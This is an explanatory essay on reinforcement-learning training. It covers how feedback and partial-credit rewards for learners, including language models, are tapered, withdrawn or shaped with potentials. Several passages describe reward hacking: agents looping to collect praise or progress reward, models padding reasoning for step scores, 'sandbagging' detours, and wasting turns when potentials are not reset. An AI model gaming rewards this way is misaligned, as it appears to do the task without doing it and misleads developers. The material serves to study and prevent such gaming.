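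The researchers also trained the robot with an older method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which learns to predict the feedback for each action and chooses the action with the highest predicted feedback. With TAMER, the robot learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that the trainer built from parts, and it tended to forget earlier lessons.

One test shows how tapering can make TAMER unlearn a behaviour. The trainer taught the robot to stay still in front of the ball by giving many rapid rewards that added up to a large signal, then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. The trainer gave it a single reward for this, and it moved forward.

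For example, suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 10 for staying and 6 for moving, and corrects half of any error in its prediction. After a reward of 1 for staying, its prediction for staying falls to 10 + ½ × (1 − 10) = 5.5, which is lower than the 6 for moving. With COACH, the same reward would have made staying more likely.

*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of TAMER that makes no update when the feedback is zero. A trainer using this version could stop praising a habit abruptly and leave it intact, but could destroy it by tapering the praise gradually.

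The robot results are somewhat biased towards COACH, because the trainer was one of its inventors and used the style of training it was designed for. Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, also point out that COACH was compared only with the original TAMER, not with its later versions or ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to a deep neural network, which learned tasks in Minecraft from 10 to 15 minutes of live human feedback. The original COACH failed at some of those tasks.

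Shah and colleagues later found a flaw in the original COACH algorithm. In many tasks a reward counts for less the later it comes, but COACH ignores this discount. In their example, the learner can go one way for 10 points soon or the other way for about 14 points, most of which come later. COACH always favours the 14 points, even when the discount is steep enough to make the early 10 the better choice.

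The corrected version, E-COACH, works with feedback that gives the immediate reward for each action, the action's advantage, or a mark of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For the marks, the proof assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the feedback it receives, although the general guarantee is only that it reaches a local optimum. A trainer who gives these marks never tapers approval, because a correct action earns 1 however often the learner has done it. Tapering therefore saves the trainer work but isn't necessary for learning. The proof also requires the marks to match the behaviour the trainer finally wants, so it doesn't show that permanent approval for a partial step is safe.

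### What a missing mark does to the update

Trainers mean different things by silence. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes research in which some trainers rewarded correct actions and ignored mistakes, while others mainly punished mistakes. Experience of training pets partly influenced which strategy they used. In another study, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them whether the learner would take it as positive or negative. The learner then did well only if its interpretation matched what the trainer meant.

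Developers have to decide what their software does with a missing mark. Most algorithms for training language models use some form of policy-gradient update, which resembles the COACH formula but subtracts an average:

change = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s).

The score is r, and b is the average score the model has been getting. Suppose b is 0.15, and a reviewer who would normally give a precise plan 0.2 gives it no mark. The effect depends on how the developers handle this:

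| What the developers do | r − b | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the unmarked plan out | None | No update from this plan |
| Record a score of 0 | 0 − 0.15 = −0.15 | This plan becomes less likely |
| Have reviewers mark a random quarter of all plans, and average over those | 0.2 − 0.15 = +0.05 for each precise plan marked | The same update on average, with about twice the random error |

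A mark of 0.2 would have made the plan more likely. Recording the missing mark as zero makes it less likely, even though the reviewer had no objection to the plan. In a project that Zhang and colleagues describe, trainers gave rewards of +0.5 or −0.5 and the software recorded silence as a reward of zero. The learner did well when the feedback was consistent and worse when it wasn't.

Random gaps in approval do less harm. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) used simulated trainers that differed in how often they gave feedback and how consistently correct it was. Greater consistency made an important difference to the learner's performance, but more frequent feedback did not necessarily improve it. Developers with a limited budget for human reviewers may therefore do better to have them mark fewer answers more carefully.

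If a learner is trained on a reward model's scores rather than directly on reviewers' judgments, it may never go without feedback, because the reward model scores every answer.

A score of zero doesn't always teach a model to abandon what it was doing, either. Suppose a model plans in nine attempts out of ten, and the developers suddenly score every attempt at zero while b is still 0.2. Each attempt then has r − b = −0.2. In the simplest policy, a single parameter sets the odds of planning, and the last term of the update is 0.1 for an attempt with a plan and −0.9 for one without. Leaving out α, ten typical attempts change the parameter as follows:

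- Nine attempts with a plan: 9 × (−0.2 × 0.1) = −0.18
- One attempt without a plan: 1 × (−0.2 × −0.9) = +0.18

The model gets many small pushes away from planning and one large push back towards it, and these cancel exactly. As Arumugam and colleagues explain, subtracting the same baseline whatever the action generally leaves the average update unchanged. Unlike a pigeon that no longer gets food, this model would on average keep planning as often as before. Only random drift or a reward for something else would change that.

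Planning will decline only if it receives zeros more often than its alternatives do. If the developers score plans at zero but still reward attempts made without a plan, the model will learn to stop planning. This could also happen by accident if reviewers get bored with good plans and stop marking them, and the software records the missing marks as zeros.

### Simulated learners whose reward stopped

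Learners that estimate the value of each action do show extinction. In *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs*, Walther, Diekmann and colleagues (2021) trained a deep Q-network. This learner uses a neural network to estimate each action's value, called Q, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. When an action brings less reward than expected, its estimate falls.

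The learner was a simulated robot in a T-shaped maze. It earned 1 point for reaching the end of either arm, plus 10 more if it chose the left. After 300 trials under red light, the researchers changed the light to white and removed the extra 10 points. The robot kept choosing the left arm as reliably as before for about 50 trials, then chose it less and less often. When the red light came back after another 300 trials, the robot preferred the left arm again, even though the extra points had not been restored.

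Psychologists call this return "renewal", and it also occurs in animals. *What Neuroscience Can Teach AI About Learning in Continuously Changing Environments* (2025) explains that animals suppress an extinguished behaviour rather than unlearn it, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with how neural networks learn. The maze robot shows that a network can do something similar if it keeps practising on old experiences. The robot stored its last 5,000 steps and learned from random samples of them, so its network had to account for both the large reward under red light and the small one under white, and it learned to represent the two lights differently. When the robot could store only 150 steps, it abandoned the left arm sooner and did not return to it. *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior* also found extinction and renewal in a simulated agent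 in a three-dimensional maze, though there the preference faded quickly once the reward stopped.

Policy-gradient training of language models usually uses fresh answers and discards old ones, so the robot with the small memory may be the closer comparison. But a language model is much larger than the robot's network, which had four hidden layers of 64 units, and could keep traces of an old behaviour without any stored examples. The maze experiments therefore give developers a reason to test for renewal but don't show whether they will find it. Developers who have trained a shortcut out of a coding model on one set of projects should also look for it in the kind of project where it used to earn reward.

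A learner also has to try the alternative to discover that the rules have changed. In a second maze, Walther and colleagues taught the robot to walk around an area where it lost 20 points, then removed the penalty. In most of their simulations, the robot chose a random move 30% of the time, so it eventually crossed the area and found the shorter route. When they made random moves rare, it kept taking the longer route. *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) similarly concludes, from agents that imitate features of mental disorders, that avoidance persists unless the training actively overrides it. Likewise, a coding model that always writes a plan never finds out how it would do without one.

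### Would occasional approval make a model's behaviour last?

Animals that get food for only some responses often keep responding longer once the food stops. The policy-gradient formula gives no reason to expect that approving a language model's good plans only occasionally will make the model keep producing them longer once approval stops.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy makes this easy to calculate. With a penalty of strength β, training tends towards a policy in which a reward of r has multiplied the starting odds of a behaviour by e^(r/β). Suppose the model plans 20% of the time at first, and β is 0.1. The developers can then approve plans in three ways:

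| Approval during training | Average reward for a plan | How often the model ends up planning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for every plan | 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.2 for a random quarter, other plans left out of the update | 0.2 | 65%, with more random variation on the way |
| 0.2 for a random quarter, other plans scored 0 | 0.05 | 29% |

If the developers then end the approval but keep training with the same penalty, all three models will drift back towards 20%. The model that starts at 65% has to pass 29% on its way down, and from there it follows the same path as the model that started at 29%. In this simple case, occasional approval makes the behaviour no more durable than more frequent approval does. If training ends, the parameters stop changing and the behaviour stays as it is, however often the developers approved it.

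Some artificial learners do persist longer after occasional reward, because they have features that this update lacks. Crossley, Horvitz and colleagues (2015), in *Expanding the role of striatal cholinergic interneurons and the midbrain dopamine system*, simulated part of the brain's reward system. Their network learned to respond over 300 trials, with a reward either every time or half the time, and then went through 300 more trials without reward. Averaged over 50 simulations, its responding declined more slowly when it had been rewarded half the time.

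The network keeps a running prediction P of its reward and updates it after each trial:

new P = P + α_P × (R − P).

R is 1 for a reward and 0 for none, and α_P sets how fast P updates. Constant reward brings P to 1, and reward half the time brings it to about 0.5. After rewards stop, the simulated dopamine signal stays at zero while P is above 0.25, and low dopamine weakens the connections that produce the response. P has to halve twice to fall from 1 to 0.25, but only once from 0.5. If the network keeps responding, the strongest weakening therefore lasts about twice as long after constant reward as after reward half the time.

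The result depends on the rule that disappointment weakens the response directly. In the policy-gradient update, disappointment also pushes the model away from the alternatives whenever it tries them, so the pushes cancel out.

Letting the learner keep track of its rewards can also produce the effect. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) notes that standard models treat extinction as unlearning and so can't explain why an old behaviour returns so quickly. Redish and colleagues therefore built an agent that can distinguish situations by how recently it got a reward. According to *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear*, this agent persists longer after partial reward because partial reward makes the later absence of reward harder to distinguish from training. *A flexible and generalizable model of online latent-state learning* gives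 a related explanation, in which the learner gradually changes its belief about which hidden situation it is in.

There is also a computer model of the reversal that experimenters have found within individual animals. *Affective–associative two-process theory* (Lowe, Almér and colleagues, 2017) simulated two experiments with opposite results. In one, rats heard two sounds, each of which called for a different lever. Pressing the correct lever earned a reward every time after one sound and half the time after the other, and the rats kept responding longer to the half-rewarded sound. In the other, people saw two colours that called for the same response, and they kept responding longer to the fully rewarded colour.

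Lowe and colleagues' network learns to expect both rewards and missing rewards, and either expectation can influence its choice. In the rats' task, the expectation of no food became linked to the half-rewarded lever. Once all food stopped, that expectation arose after both sounds, so it supported the correct choice after one sound and the wrong choice after the other. In the people's task, both colours called for the same response, so the expectation did not give the half-rewarded colour this advantage.

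In ordinary human-feedback training, a language model's input does not include its earlier scores, so it has no record of how long ago the model last earned approval. An assistant that keeps a user's comments in its conversation does have such a record, and might respond to a run of silence much as Redish and colleagues' agent does. None of these simulations used a language model, so this still needs to be tested.

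### Group scoring and a step the model no longer needs

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train language models that replaces the long-run average with a comparison inside a small group. The model answers the same prompt several times. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

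In the invented bug-repair case, reproducing the bug earns 0.2, a plausible plan earns 0.2 and a working fix earns 1. Suppose all eight attempts at a bug reproduce it and include a good plan, but none fixes it. Each earns 0.4, which is also the average, so every advantage is zero and the partial credit has no effect on the model. The partial credit also cancels out if two of the eight fix the bug. Those two earn 1.4 and the rest earn 0.4, which gives the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

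This looks like the tapering of a human trainer, since approval stops affecting the model once every attempt earns it. But the developers haven't withdrawn the approval, and it takes effect again as soon as one attempt misses it:

| The eight attempts | With a fix and a plan | With a fix but no plan | With a plan but no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None fixes the bug | – | – | 0 |
| Two fix it | +1.73 | – | −0.58 |
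| Six fix it, one of them without a plan | +0.65 | +0.18 | −1.71 |
| All eight fix it, one of them without a plan | +0.38 | −2.65 | – |

In the last row, seven attempts earn 1.4 and one earns 1.2. The average is 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.066, so the lower-scoring attempt gets an advantage of −0.175 / 0.066, or −2.65. This is the largest advantage in the table, positive or negative, and it penalizes a working repair for skipping the plan. When only six attempts succeed, a successful attempt that skips the plan still gets a slightly positive advantage, because most of the variation in reward comes from the difference between success and failure. The pressure to write a plan is therefore strongest once the model succeeds every time and may no longer need one.

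Making the reward for plans smaller doesn't help much. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.2, the deviation and the standard deviation would both shrink tenfold, and the lowest-scoring attempt would still get an advantage of −2.65. The advantage is −√7 whenever seven of eight attempts tie and one does worse, by whatever amount. The reduction would matter only if it made the reward negligible next to the tiny constant that programmers often add to the standard deviation. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantage would shrink from −0.175 to −0.0175, so a gradual reduction would work as the developers intended.

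These groups become rare as planning becomes a habit. If the model skips the plan in 1% of attempts, about 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one attempt without a plan. The reward for plans has no effect in more than nine groups out of ten, and a developer who looked only at average updates could conclude that it had faded out by itself. But the remaining groups are still enough to discourage the model from working without a plan.

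A reviewer's lapse can have the same effect. If all eight attempts deserve full marks but the reviewer forgets one plan mark and the software records it as zero, that attempt also gets −2.65. Random lapses mostly add noise, but if reviewers forget the mark more often for short plans, the model will learn to write longer ones.

The developers have to delete the reward for plans to end the requirement. All eight repairs then get a reward of 1.2 with or without a plan, and every advantage is zero. The model can skip the plan without a penalty but has no incentive to, so it may keep writing plans out of habit. The reward for fixes will sustain the habit only if plans help with bugs that the model still sometimes fails to repair. Otherwise the habit will last until something else discourages it, such as a length penalty or the penalty for drifting from a starting policy that seldom planned.

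## Why learners settle on partial progress

A coding model that keeps writing plans after they stop earning anything wastes some time, but it still repairs bugs. It is worse if the model stops at the plan and never learns to make the repair. A learner can settle on partial progress for three reasons:

- It earns approval every time it repeats a step, so repeating the step pays better than going on.
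- It earns enough for the step that attempting the whole task, which may fail, isn't worth the risk.
- It drifts towards behaviour it already favours, whether or not anybody rewards that behaviour.

Withdrawing approval takes away a repeated payment or a safe one. It can't stop drift, which doesn't depend on approval.

### Six drafts against one repair

In the bug-repair case so far, an attempt could earn the 0.2 for a plausible plan only once. Suppose the software instead gives 0.2 for every new draft. Six drafts then earn 1.2, more than the 1 for a working fix. The model has a limited number of turns, so working on a fix leaves fewer for drafts. If a draft takes one turn and a fix takes six, trying to fix the bug means giving up six drafts, and the model would lose 0.2 even if the fix were certain to work. If a fix takes three turns, it replaces drafts worth 0.6, so trying it earns more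 on average only if it succeeds more than 60% of the time.

In an early machine case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place at the same time. When the agent got extra reward for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward indefinitely. A loop like this gives a net reward only if the penalty for riding away is smaller than the reward for riding closer. For example, if the agent gained 1 point for each metre closer and lost nothing for each metre back, a lap that went 20 metres closer and 20 metres back would gain 20 points. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such reward formulas go wrong.

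### How people create praise loops

Human trainers can create the same kind of loop without noticing. Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. They traced it to people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward, which lets an agent return to where it started with a net gain in reward. The problem appears when the agent gives nearly as much weight to later rewards as to immediate ones.

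That weight is the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the learner multiplies a reward for each step it has to wait. Suppose a dog is standing outside a house. Going in earns 1 and ends the session, stepping back earns nothing, and stepping forward again earns 0.5. Walking back and forth forever is then worth

0.5γ / (1 − γ²).

With γ = 0.5 this is 0.33, so the dog should go in. With γ = 0.9 it is about 2.4, so the dog should stay outside. The loop becomes the better choice when γ is above about 0.78. Developers could choose a low γ to break such loops, but the learner would then give little weight to distant results, such as tests that run forty turns later. Developers of language models commonly set γ to 1 because every answer has a limited length, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. A loop that keeps earning reward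 then stops only when the answer reaches that limit.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, measured how often people create praise loops. A virtual dog had to walk up the left side of a nine-tile grid and along the top to a house in the far corner, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people rated single steps by 24 different dogs on a scale from −1, a mild shock, to 1, a few treats. They also judged which mixtures of scolding and praise a dog would like. By these judgements, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that would leave the dog better off.

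One such loop went up the path, part of the way along the top, and back through the garden to the start. It earned an average total of +1.20, even though it crossed the garden. Many participants praised any step onto the path, including steps back towards the start. The results hardly changed when the researchers labelled the scale only with physical consequences or only with words.

People slowly reduced their praise as the dog improved. In a later experiment, 41 people trained a single dog that improved for four days and then performed perfectly for seven. Praise for the steps before the last one fell by about 0.05 a day but still averaged about 0.43 after the perfect days. If people's feedback followed the advantage, as MacGlashan and colleagues proposed, praise for steps the dog never missed should have been close to zero by then. The total for the loop through the garden had fallen to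 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People who taper at this rate may eventually remove some loops, though a fast learner could find them before then.

The researchers then had 180 people train programs that actually learned. Each person had ten days to train one of six programs, each of which controlled a dog. Two of the programs treated feedback as information about which actions were correct, and the other four treated it as reward to collect. Nearly all the dogs learned to stay on the path, but only those run by the first two programs consistently went into the house. The others tended to stay on the path and earn praise there.

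Participants did not cut their praise when a dog exploited it. Reward collectors that could plan ahead finished the task less often than those that learned by trial and error, and participants gave them slightly more praise for the intermediate steps. A more capable learner can therefore finish less often because it is better at finding what earns reward.

All four programs learned the task from a simulated trainer that rewarded only reaching the house and punished stepping backwards or into the garden, so the participants' way of giving feedback probably caused the failures. The participants were untrained people in short online sessions, and a professional animal trainer might have noticed the loop and stopped rewarding it. But human-feedback training also treats people's judgements as reward to maximise, while many of the people giving them may mean only "that was right". COACH avoids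 this particular problem because it applies each piece of feedback to recent actions without adding up future praise.

### When the whole task isn't worth the risk

A single payment can also hold a learner back if it might lose that payment by continuing. Suppose the coding model keeps the 0.4 for reproducing the bug and planning if it stops there, but a failed patch cancels it. Stopping earns 0.4 for certain, and continuing earns 1.4 with probability p. Continuing pays only if

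1.4p > 0.4,

which means that p has to be above about 29%. A model that fixes one bug in 200 would learn to stop, and would then get no practice at fixing bugs. If the developers cut the partial payment to a total of 0.05, the model would need a success rate of only about 5% for continuing to pay. That still isn't low enough for this model.

A learner can also settle for avoiding losses because its reward omits the rest of the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play video games using a reward model learned from comparisons between one- or two-second clips of play. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one test with simulated judges, they collected them all at the beginning. The agent that played Pong, a simple table-tennis game, then sometimes learned to avoid losing points but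 not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

The reward model unintentionally rewarded long rallies. It was trained only on early clips, although the agent's play changed during training, and it captured only part of what counted in the game. The agent needed approval for scoring, so withdrawing approval for defence would have made things worse. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people should give feedback throughout learning. People could still give less of it over time, as in the main experiments, where the rate of new comparisons roughly halved each time the length of training doubled.

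Approval for partial progress also helped in one of their games, the driving game Enduro. Random moves seldom take the player past another car, so an agent that learns only from the score struggles to get started. The human judges tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their judgements outperformed a standard algorithm trained on the real score. The human-feedback result came from a single run, but it fits the usual reason for approving partial progress. People kept judging throughout that run, so the result doesn't show what would have happened if their approval had ended.

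### Animals that delayed their own food

Some learners go back to an old tendency even when it reduces their reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes cases from 14 years of commercial training with more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. For one display, the Brelands taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank", usually four or five coins for each portion of food. A pig did this quickly at first, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Making the pigs hungrier did not help, and eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer got enough to eat in a day.

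A raccoon that had to put coins in a box had similar trouble. It let go of a single coin only after rubbing it against the inside of the box. With two coins, it rubbed them together for seconds or even minutes, and the rubbing got worse even though it earned no reward. In another display, chickens had to peck plastic capsules off a slide, but about a fifth of them began to drag the capsules into the cage and pound them on the floor.

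The Brelands called this "instinctive drift". Pigs root for food, raccoons rub and wash it, and chickens pound seed pods and insects. The trained behaviour gradually gave way to these older patterns. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) compared the process to Pavlovian conditioning, in which a signal for food comes to produce behaviour that normally goes with food. On this account, the pig begins to treat the coin as something to eat because food often follows it.

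The unnecessary movements that rats kept in their bar presses didn't stop them from getting food, whereas the pigs' rooting delayed it. A trainer who stopped approving the pigs' first steps towards the bank wouldn't have reduced the rooting, because nobody had approved it. The Brelands selected their examples from their own failures, gave few counts and had no comparison groups, so we can't tell from their cases how common drift is. But the same problem appeared in pig after pig, so it's unlikely to be explained by one odd animal.

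The closest counterpart in a language model is the penalty for moving away from its starting policy. If the starting model tends to answer with a plan and no patch, the penalty helps preserve that habit even when plans receive no reward. The comparison is limited because a large enough reward for repairs can outweigh the penalty. Developers can look for drift by comparing the model with its starting version to see whether the behaviour was already common before any reward. If it was, and it receives no reward now, removing the reward for plans won't help.

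### Credit that cancels out by the end

Repeated and safe payments are faults in the reward, so developers can correct them there. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for partial progress without changing which policy is best. The developers give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. It can stand for how far the work has got. They then pay the learner for changes in potential:

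credit for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem states that adding this credit to the task's own reward leaves the best policy the same, whatever potential the developers choose. The proof is short for attempts that end. Take γ = 1, and let an attempt pass through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. Its total credit is

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

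Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel (a telescoping sum). If the developers set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt can end, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting situation, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best one stays the best. With a discount factor below 1, the credit at step t is multiplied by γᵗ and the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which is still −Φ(s₀) when the final potential is 0.

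*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse, that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy come out best in some task unless the developers know more about the task. With such a reward, two routes between the same situations could earn different amounts, and in some task that difference would decide which route the learner takes. Yi and Song (2026), in *HARNESSMDP*, make this point about agents built on language models, which may earn bonuses for actions such as checking or revising their work. Suppose submitting at once produces work worth 0.90, and an extra check uses up time and lowers this to 0.88. A bonus of 0.05 for checking would make the unnecessary check the better choice.

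For the bug-repair model, the developers could set the potential to 0 at the start, 0.2 once the model has reproduced the bug, 0.4 once it also has a plausible plan, and 0 again when the attempt ends. Reproducing the bug and planning still earn 0.2 each. If the model then stops, it loses 0.4. If it fixes the bug, it gets 1 and loses 0.4, so the last step earns 0.6. The table compares these totals with fixed bonuses of 0.2 for the reproduction and for every draft:

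| What the model does | Total with fixed bonuses | Total with potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the bug, writes one plan and stops | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reproduces the bug, writes six drafts and stops | 1.4 | 0 |
| Reproduces the bug, writes one plan and fixes it | 1.4 | 1 |
| Fixes the bug without either step | 1 | 1 |

With potentials, a second draft earns nothing because the model already has a plan. If the model deletes the plan, it loses 0.2, which it gets back by writing the plan again. At the end, the model loses the credit whether it succeeds or fails. A trainer can't do this with a pigeon, because the trainer can't take back food the bird has eaten.

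### Why the credit can stay, and when it does any good

In theory, developers never have to withdraw credit of this kind, because it can't make an unfinished repair earn more reward than a finished one. Some learners keep an estimate of each action's value. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that such a learner makes the same updates if it starts with estimates based on the potentials instead of getting the credit. The credit therefore works like a first guess about which situations are promising, and the learner corrects that guess with experience.

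Most training of language models uses policy-gradient updates instead, and the effect then depends on how the update uses the credit:

| How the update uses the credit | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Adds it up over the whole attempt | The credit cancels, so the model learns only from the outcome |
| Adds it up from each step to the end | Every action in situation s has Φ(s) subtracted, which leaves the average update unchanged |
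| Gives each step only its own change in potential | The model can learn from good steps in failed attempts, but the theorem no longer protects the result |

Ordinary group scoring belongs in the first row. If all eight attempts at a bug fail, each totals 0, so the credit is harmless but useless. In the second row, adding up the later credit leaves −Φ(s), which acts like a baseline and can at best reduce random variation.

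In the third row, the plan earns its 0.2 and only the final step takes the 0.4 loss. This can get learning started, but it also encourages planning whether or not plans help, unless the potential equals the model's actual chance of success from that situation. In that case, a plan that doesn't change that chance earns nothing on average, and a useful plan earns exactly its advantage. The chance changes as the model learns, so the developers have to keep measuring it.

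### Where the proof can fail

The software must reset the potential to 0 however an attempt ends, including by time limit or crash, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose it resets the potential when the model submits a patch but not when the model runs out of turns. A model that writes a plan and then wastes its remaining turns keeps 0.4, while one that submits a patch earns 1 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Wasting turns therefore earns more on average until p passes 40%.

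The measure of progress doesn't have to be accurate for the theorem to hold. If a reviewer gives an impressive but useless plan a potential of 0.9, the model gains a lot when it writes the plan and loses the same amount by the end. A poor measure can still slow learning, because it makes the wrong situations look promising. The measure does have to be consistent, however. If a reviewer rates a plan 0.4 when it is new and 0.3 when it comes up again, every rewrite can earn another 0.1. The software can prevent this by storing the first rating and reusing it.

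Developers can get step ratings without human reviewers by having a model finish the work from each step many times and counting its successes. This saves money, but Yang and colleagues report that one comparison found these ratings were often worse than human ones, and that combining the two improved them.

Human judges are a harder problem because they give praise, while the formula needs the change in progress from one step to the next. To follow the formula, a judge would have to punish a step back by as much as the step forward had earned, and take back all the credit for progress at the end of even a successful attempt. The people in the dog experiments did neither. It might be better to ask judges to rate how far the work has got and have software calculate the changes. Judges would then only have to describe the situation, although they would need to use the scale consistently from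 one step to the next.

### Padded reasoning in language models

If developers add up positive scores for the steps of a written mathematical solution, a longer solution earns more. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8. The model could add three harmless restatements of the question, each scoring 1, or stop after its first step:

| How the scores count | Original solution | With three restatements | First step only |
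|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Weakest step | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Change in potential, returning to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Summing or averaging step scores rewards padding. Scoring by the weakest step removes that incentive, since an extra step can't raise the minimum. But it doesn't penalize padding, and a model can still get a high score by stopping before the difficult part. Like potential-based credit, this rule therefore needs a reward for the correct answer.

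If a reward model is trained on comparisons between clips of equal length, adding a constant to the score of every moment changes none of the predicted preferences. The comparisons therefore can't determine whether an extra moment should raise or lower the total reward. Christiano and colleagues shifted their predicted rewards to an average of zero and also made all attempts in their tasks the same length, so their agents couldn't gain reward by making an attempt longer. Language models choose when to stop, so their developers have to decide how much an extra step should add to or subtract from the total.

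Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, tested credit based on potentials in mathematical reasoning. They describe learned process reward models as open to gaming, and measure progress from the model's own results instead. Their method divides a solution into segments. At each boundary, it makes the model answer at once, several times, in at most 16 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of correct answers is the potential. Each segment then gets

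outcome + 0.3 × (γΦ(after) − Φ(before)).

Here γ depends on the segment's length, falling from 1 for very short segments to 0.9 for long ones. A long segment that leaves the potential unchanged at 0.8 gets −0.08 inside the brackets, while one that leaves it unchanged at 0.1 gets −0.01. The penalty for padding is therefore largest when the model already nearly has the answer. Ai and colleagues deliberately break the theorem's conditions by penalizing length. They instead prove a weaker guarantee, that a correct solution always gets a higher total reward than a wrong one.

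Ai and colleagues also criticise an earlier method, MRT, which gives each segment a bonus of 0.3 × (outcome − Φ(before)), where Φ(before) is the potential at the start of the segment. A correct solution whose two segments start at potentials of 0.2 and 0.7 gets bonuses of 0.24 and 0.09, a total of 0.33. If the model's reasoning then becomes confused, so that the potential drops to 0.1 before recovering through 0.7, two more bonuses of 0.27 and 0.09 raise the total to 0.69. They call this "sandbagging", because a model could increase its total bonus by creating difficulties and then resolving them. Whether it would learn to do so depends on the update. If each segment gets only its own bonus, the potential before it acts as a baseline, and the detour brings no advantage on average.

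The researchers compared both methods with GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems, with the average length of the output in tokens:

| Starting model | Outcome only (GRPO) | MRT | SHAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 52.1%, 6,111 | 51.9%, 4,632 | 54.7%, 4,165 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 55.6%, 5,416 | 57.1%, 4,238 | 59.4%, 3,765 |
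| Qwen3-4B | 74.4%, 9,650 | 74.2%, 8,295 | 77.5%, 7,404 |

Models trained with SHAPE were about three percentage points more accurate than those trained with outcome rewards alone and used 23% to 32% fewer tokens. MRT, which has no length penalty, achieved most of that reduction, so these averages give no sign that its models added unnecessary steps to collect bonuses. The models with no step rewards produced the longest outputs. Long reasoning is therefore poor evidence that a model is gaming its process rewards, and developers need to check whether the extra steps raise the chance of a correct answer. SHAPE also changed how it divided solutions and shared credit among tokens, so the gain in accuracy isn't due to potentials alone.

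Developers can avoid these problems by giving no credit for intermediate steps, if the model succeeds often enough to learn from outcomes. Yi and Song trained a small controller that chose what an unchanged language model should do next, such as look something up, draft, check, revise or submit. They rewarded only the quality of the final work. Quality rose by 18.2 percentage points on adapted customer-service tasks, 13.2 on database tasks and 10.0 on coding tasks. However, the controller learned from recorded attempts and could only strengthen useful patterns already in the records. The same scoring system produced the training rewards and the test results, which may have inflated the measured gains.

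Unlike fixed bonuses, a potential measured from the model's own success gives less credit for progress on each problem as the model becomes competent at it, without anyone scheduling the reduction. On a problem the model can already answer, the potential starts near 1, so no step can raise it much and the credit almost disappears.

The method is weakest early in training, when the model most needs credit for partial progress. A coding model that fixes one bug in 200 will seldom succeed in any of its trial repairs, so the measured potential will usually be zero before and after a good plan. Each trial repair also takes many turns, unlike a 16-token answer to a mathematics problem. The developers would have to use a fixed measure or human judgement instead at this stage, and then decide how long to rely on it.

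## Phasing out intermediate rewards in language-model training

Developers who begin with a fixed measure of progress, or with people's judgements, need a rule for when to stop relying on it. Suppose the reward for an attempt is

total = outcome reward + w × intermediate reward.

Phasing out the intermediate reward then means lowering its weight w. The rules in use differ in what makes w fall:

| What triggers the reduction | What happens to the weight |
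|---|---|
| Elapsed training time | It follows a preset curve, such as 1 − t/T at step t of T |
| Stages | It drops to 0 for one kind of credit after another, at preset steps |
| Measured competence | It falls as the success rate rises |
| A constraint on final performance | It equals 1/(1 + α), and α rises while the model does worse than a comparison model |
| Retirement of met criteria | It drops to 0 for any criterion that no longer separates one answer from another |

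The first rule, which researchers call annealing, is older than language models. In 2010, Knox and Stone combined people's feedback with a task's own reward and reduced the weight of the feedback as training went on.

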